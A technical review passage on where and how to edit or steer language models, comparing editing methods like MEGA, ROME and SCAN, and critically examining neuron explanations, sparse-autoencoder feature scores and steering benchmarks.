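All these tests examine the model before the edit. A March 2026 study, *The Anatomy of an Edit*, looks at what changed afterwards. It applies the log-probability increase score described earlier to each attention and feed-forward layer, before and after editing:

ΔC = C_edited − C_original

The study computes this for the new answer and the old one, then compares about 50 successful edits with about 50 failures for each of four editing methods. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, support for the new answer came mainly from middle and late attention layers. Attention and feed-forward layers together suppressed the old answer.

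The study used this pattern to choose where to steer the model. Its method, MEGA, learns a map from activations on the original prompts to activations on prompts that express the new fact, and applies it across a range of layers. A separate detector switches the steering off for prompts that seem unrelated. On 120 CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL, MEGA succeeded in 99% of cases and on 93% of paraphrases, compared with 100% and 80% for ROME. Specificity was 87% for MEGA and 86% for ROME.

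Steering at other layers tests whether attribution chose the original layers well. The table shows two versions of the steering for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. One steers only the attention output, and the other steers the residual stream just after attention has added to it.

| Layers steered | Attention only, success | Attention only, specificity | Stream after attention, success | Stream after attention, specificity |
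|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | 0.8% | 100.0% | 1.7% | 97.8% |
| 20–36 | 85.8% | 87.7% | 98.3% | 87.1% |
| 31–47 | 22.5% | 93.3% | 100.0% | 87.1% |

When only attention was steered, the middle layers worked much better, as expected from the attribution. But MEGA normally steers the stream after attention, and that version worked just as well in the last 17 layers as in the middle ones. The attribution therefore helped rule out early layers, but it didn't identify the only good range.

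The specificity figures are weak evidence about the sites. They are highest where the steering did almost nothing, and identical in the two ranges where steering the stream worked. The detector probably determines specificity, since it selects which prompts the steering affects. The detector also didn't protect other facts about the same subject very well. On a second dataset, Llama 2 kept 33% of these facts after MEGA and 53% after ROME.

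Attribution after an edit may also show where the effect travels through the model rather than which weights to change. ROME changes a feed-forward matrix at layer 17 of GPT-2 XL, but most of the support for the new answer appears in attention layers, and steering the feed-forward outputs in layers 15 to 40 succeeded only 3% of the time. ROME still scored 100% on the 120 edits used to compare the methods, so these results don't rule out feed-forward weights as an editing site.

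### Choosing a layer by the strength of its activations

A simpler approach is to choose a layer that responds strongly to the fact. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, start from the length of a layer's activation vector, which is the square root of the sum of its neurons' squared activations. Their final rule also considers how much the layer's output must change. In simplified form, it picks the layer with the smallest value of

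required change in output / (size of the weight matrix × strength of activation)

They then edit this layer and the ones on either side of it. In a test on Llama 3 8B, with 500 rounds of ten CounterFact edits, editing a fixed layer performed worst, editing only the layer chosen by the rule did better, and editing its neighbours as well did best. Adding the neighbours triples the number of edited layers, so only the comparison between the fixed layer and the chosen one isolates the choice of layer.

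The rule makes sense for efficacy, because a strong activation on the target allows a smaller change to the weights. But it measures only one term of the activation ratio derived earlier and leaves out activity on other text.

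## Whether easily explained features are easier to control

An editor could also choose neurons by reading descriptions of them. Language models can write a short explanation of what a neuron responds to, such as "years between 2000 and 2003", and a second step scores the explanation by how well it predicts when the neuron fires. The score doesn't measure what happens when someone changes the neuron. In steering experiments, easily explained features have been at best slightly easier to control.

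### How a program explains and scores a neuron

The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on a large sample of text and record where the neuron fires.
2. Show some of these passages to a second model, with the firing tokens marked, and ask it for a short description.
3. Give the description to a scoring model, ask it to predict where the neuron fires in new passages, and compare the predictions with the real activations.

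In 2023 Bills and others used GPT-4 to explain about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL this way. The scoring model predicted an activation for every token, and the score was the correlation with the true values. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced cheaper tests. In "detection", the scoring model predicts whether a passage activates the feature, and in "fuzzing" it predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate it. Fuzzing scores agreed best with human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for the older method).

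None of these tests changes the model. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation, although no simple description covers the passages where it fires. To score such effects, they amplify the feature while the model writes and measure how much more likely the description becomes given the new text:

S = average of [log p(description | text with the feature amplified) − log p(description | ordinary text)]

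Features were compared at equal KL divergence from the unaltered model, because a strong enough push makes any effect easy to describe. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the score for how easily a feature's effects can be explained had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing score, which measures how easily its firing can be explained.

What activates a feature can differ from what the feature does to the model's output. *From Input to Output* (2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on text about cats and, when amplified, makes the model write more affectionately. Someone who knew only that the feature fires on text about cats would not expect this effect from editing it.

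### Testing explanations by swapping activations

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked the GPT-4 explanations in two ways. They first sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. For each neuron, they collected sentences that fitted the explanation and sentences that made the neuron fire.

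The neurons fired on only 64% of the sentences that fitted their explanations, and only 50% of the sentences they fired on fitted those explanations. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on Wednesday but not on Thursday, and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

An explanation can score high despite such errors because the original test used only ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires on "2000" but its explanation reads "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random passages will expose the mistake.

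The second check tested whether the neurons carry the concept in the explanation. For example, Huang and colleagues ran the model on "The year after 2000 is", which it completes with "2001", and saved the activations of chosen neurons. They then inserted those activations while the model processed "The year after 2023 is". If those neurons carry the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

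Huang and colleagues ran tests of this kind for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, choosing neurons by explanation score, at random, or by how strongly their activation correlated with the relevant tokens. Choosing by explanation score did about as well as choosing at random on most tasks. It did better for numbers, but still far worse than choosing by correlation. They conclude that using these explanations to decide which neurons to edit would work about as well as picking neurons at random.

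The correlation is also based only on firing. It favours neurons that are active on the relevant tokens and inactive on others, much like the earlier selectivity scores. Firing is therefore relevant, and the explanations failed at least partly because they summarised it badly. The correlation did have an advantage, though, because it was computed from the same inputs as the test. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. Swapping a single neuron did not change the model's behaviour in any task.

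The swaps are strong evidence against using these explanations to find the neurons behind an existing behaviour. They are weaker evidence about where to add a new behaviour, because a neuron does not have to carry a concept to be an edit site, as FiNE showed by successfully editing random neurons. The swaps also did not measure side effects.

### Features that respond and features that act

Most later work studies features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. An autoencoder takes a hidden state x and computes

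a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The vector a has many more entries than x, but training keeps nearly all of them at zero while making x̂ as close to x as possible. Each entry is a feature. Its row of W_enc determines when it fires, like a neuron's input weights. Its column of W_dec is the direction it contributes, like a neuron's write vector. Unlike a neuron, a feature is not part of the language model, so a researcher steers with it by adding its W_dec column to the residual stream. Paulo and colleagues found that features get much higher explanation scores than neurons.

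*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scores the two sides of a feature separately. Both scores start from the 20 tokens that the decoder column promotes most under vocabulary projection.

The input score is the share of the feature's strongest firing tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and amplify the feature strongly. They then take the listed token that ranks highest in the model's prediction and compute

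P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is the increase in P. Since the rank is usually tiny compared with the vocabulary, a score of 0.8 means that one of the feature's own tokens now has about 80% of the probability.

Two features in Gemma 2 2B show the difference between input and output scores. One fires on the word "primary" and also projects to it, with an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it, it had no apparent effect at first, and then the model repeated "school", as though continuing from "primary". The other feature projects to "hair" but has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

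Among 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, few had both high input scores and high output scores. Features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third had high output scores. The few that had both were often awkward to steer with. One that projected mainly to "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly, because "contact lenses" is a common phrase.

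Arad and colleagues then counted how many of a feature's tokens appeared in steered text. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores above 0.9. Depth explains part of this gain, as features chosen only for being in later layers averaged about 0.8. The count is also biased towards features with high output scores, because both measure whether the same 20 tokens become more common.

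AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, is a more independent test. A judge model rates the text from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. In Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, a gain of 86%, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, a gain of 21%. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but they compare their filtered results with the lower scores in the original AxBench paper rather than with their own unfiltered results.

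Even these gains come partly from keeping easier concepts. The benchmark pairs each concept with one feature, so discarding a feature also discards its concept. An editor can use the filter to tell which features will steer well, but not to find a better feature for a concept whose feature steers poorly.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the features whose activations correlated best with a behaviour were not the best set for producing it. This held across several steering methods and tasks.

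### Ninety autoencoders compared

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, asked whether autoencoders with more explainable features are better for steering. They studied one middle layer each of Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B. For each model, they trained 30 autoencoders, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to about 820 active features per token.

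Wang and colleagues scored a feature's interpretability by having a judge model write a description of it from 15 short passages, then predict which of 14 others activated it. The score was the share of correct predictions, averaged over 100 features per autoencoder. Ten of the 14 passages were random, so a judge that always answered "none" would score 71% on a feature that activated on the other four but on none of those ten. For steering, they used the AxBench score, choosing the steering strength on five instructions and testing it on five others.

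Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.298 over all 90 autoencoders. This statistic is the share of autoencoder pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. The more interpretable autoencoder in a pair was therefore also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The relation between the two scores depended on sparsity. Each row below covers 15 autoencoders, and the p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if the scores were unrelated.

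| Active features per token | Kendall's τ | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| about 50 | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| about 80 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| about 160 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| about 320 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| about 520 | −0.22 | 0.28 |
| about 820 | −0.05 | 0.85 |

Only the sparsest group shows a clear relation. The negative values for the densest groups are compatible with no relation. Four of the five designs had correlations between 0.32 and 0.42, while the fifth, Gated, had −0.20. All three models had positive correlations, from 0.22 in Gemma 2 2B to 0.46 in Qwen2.5 3B.

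Some of the positive relation may come from how the test works. The AxBench judge checks the steered text for the concept named in the feature's description, which is based on the passages where the feature fires. If the description is wrong, the feature gets a low interpretability score and probably a low steering score, even if it reliably steers the model towards something else.

### Choosing features by the change in confidence

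Wang and colleagues also proposed a way to find the features that steer well. It uses the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens:

C_k = −(1/k) Σ log pᵢ

The sum runs over the k most probable tokens. They set k to 1, so C is the negative logarithm of the highest probability. They amplify one feature tenfold on a neutral prompt and record how much C changes. If the highest probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, C falls from 1.61 to 0.22, a change of −1.39. They keep the features with the largest changes in either direction.

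This score does not depend on which tokens became more or less likely, so it contains no information about meaning. It still selected better features than the output score did. The table gives average AxBench scores.

| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

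Wang and colleagues report a 52.5% improvement over the output score, but the scores in the table give an average improvement of about 30%. The larger figure appears to come from subtracting the output score's percentage gain over no selection (about 75%) from their own method's (about 128%).

Luck may also explain part of the advantage. For each autoencoder, they tried several subsets of features, some with only one to five features per direction, and kept the subset that steered best. The best of several noisy results will look good even if the signal is weak. They used subsets of the same size for the output score, but it is unclear whether they also kept the best of those.

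A large change in confidence means the model's predictions are sensitive to the feature's direction. In the earlier derivation, this sensitivity corresponds to the factor ΔᵀGΔ, which increases both an edit's effect on the target and the harm it does wherever else it acts. Most edits should also leave the model's predictions on a neutral prompt unchanged. The score could therefore predict efficacy well but locality poorly, though Wang and colleagues did not test locality.

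### What the vanishing correlation means

Wang and colleagues selected features by confidence, then compared each autoencoder's interpretability with its steering gain. The correlation was −0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.07). They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer most effectively.

The test doesn't support that conclusion, because it measures the gain as a percentage of each autoencoder's score before selection. Two hypothetical autoencoders illustrate the problem.

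| Autoencoder | Interpretability | Steering before | Steering after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 200% |
| Q | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 100% |

Q is more interpretable and steers better both before and after selection, but it gains less because it started higher. More interpretable autoencoders tended to start higher, so interpretability could have almost no correlation with the gain and still correlate positively with the final score. The interpretability score was also still based on 100 random features from each autoencoder, not the few selected ones.

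The first correlation is also limited because it compares whole autoencoders. Those with more explainable features are somewhat better for steering on average, but an editor usually has one autoencoder and must choose a feature within it. Within a single autoencoder, a feature's explainability and its usefulness for steering could be unrelated or negatively correlated. The evidence from individual features, such as the slight negative correlation that Paulo and colleagues found, gives no reason to expect a strong positive correlation.

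*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites experiments in which autoencoders with parts frozen at random values matched fully trained ones on causal editing. This result raises further doubt about whether control depends on interpretable features.

Steering also removes the main benefit an explainable firing pattern could have, because it acts whether or not the feature fires. A neuron that fires on one narrow, well-described class of text could be a good site for a weight edit even if its direction steers no better than average. None of the steering studies tested this, and Oskin's decodability result doesn't settle it because it concerns what his purpose-built units write.

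### Features that need less force

The autoencoder's weights alone contain some information about how hard a feature is to steer. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured the smallest steering strength that raised a model's refusal rate on a fixed set of 100 prompts by ten percentage points. It compared this strength with the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder column and its 50 nearest neighbours.

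Features in crowded regions tended to need less force. The rank correlation between crowding and force was −0.55 in a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, −0.29 in a layer of Gemma 2 2B, and about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3 8B, crowding predicted whether a feature could reach the target, but not how much force it needed if it could.

The likely reason is that steering one feature also moves its neighbours. If two decoder columns have a cosine similarity of 0.5, a push of strength 10 along one is also a push of about 5 along the other. This adds to the intended effect when both features promote refusal, but causes a side effect when the neighbour represents something else. Khan and colleagues left off-target effects to later work, so features that are easy to steer may turn out to have less local effects.

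### Editing facts through selected features

*SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) edits facts using features from transcoders. Transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input, so their decoder columns play nearly the same role as write vectors.

The method runs the model on the fact to be changed and records every feature that fires. It estimates each feature's influence on every later feature by activation times gradient. If the matrix A holds these direct influences, the total influence over all paths is

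B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The method keeps the features with the most influence on the old answer. Some are specific to the fact being edited, but others contribute to many facts. In one example, the model must name the mother tongue of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes, which is Dutch. Two influential features project to lists of languages, such as "Spanish, English, Arabic" and "Korean, Japanese, Indonesian". Both also fire when the prompt asks for the native language of another Dutch speaker, Arend Lijphart. Editing these features, like editing the relation neurons that Zhou and colleagues found, could therefore change the model's answers about other people.

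An editor searching by vocabulary projection would probably find these language features first. Liu and colleagues filter them out by position, keeping only features that fire on the last token of the person's name. The language features don't fire anywhere within the name, so this filter excludes them.

To test the filter, they compared the features selected for a fact with those selected for a rewording of the same fact and for a similar fact about someone else. The table gives the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either set.

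| Features kept | Qwen3 8B, reworded | Qwen3 8B, other subject | Gemma 2 2B, reworded | Gemma 2 2B, other subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All influential features | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Active at the end of the subject | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Silent at the end of the prompt | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Both conditions | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Without the subject filter, a fact shared more features with a fact about a different person than with its own rewording. The filter reversed this. A high attribution score did not mean that a feature was specific to the fact, but knowing where features fired helped to separate those that were specific from those that were not.

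The method then trains new decoder columns for the selected features so that the model gives the new answer, and stores them outside the model. For each new prompt, it finds the influential features and compares them with those of each stored edit. If the similarity exceeds 0.25, it adds the difference between the new and old decoder outputs to the model's hidden states. Otherwise the model runs unchanged.

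The table shows percentages for Llama 3.1 8B after 1,000 edits from CounterFact. GRACE and MELO also store their changes outside the original weights and apply them when a prompt's hidden state is close to a stored one.

| Method | Success | Paraphrases | Other subjects unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 97.7 | 39.6 | 45.9 |
| MELO | 90.1 | 59.7 | 48.1 |
| GRACE | 100.0 | 1.0 | 99.8 |
| SCAN | 100.0 | 86.7 | 95.1 |

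SCAN left 92.0% of the answers about other subjects unchanged in Gemma 2 2B and 93.0% in Qwen3 8B. It also preserved the models' results on six tests of general ability after 3,000 edits.

The similarity check probably accounts for most of this locality. At the same threshold of 0.25, the check alone rejected 92.1% of the prompts about other subjects in Gemma 2 and 93.1% in Qwen3, which is almost the same as the full method's locality. Feature selection still matters because it determines which prompts pass the check, and MELO's check worked much less well. But Liu and colleagues didn't train the same edit on random features, so the experiment doesn't show whether the selected features are better places to store the change.

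The CounterFact locality prompts all change the subject, which suits a method that recognises edits by the subject's features. Other facts about the same person are a harder test. Liu and colleagues count "Thomas Joannes Stieltjes was born in" as a rewording of the question about his mother tongue, although it asks for a different fact. If that prompt passes the method's check, an edit to his language could also change the birthplace the model gives.
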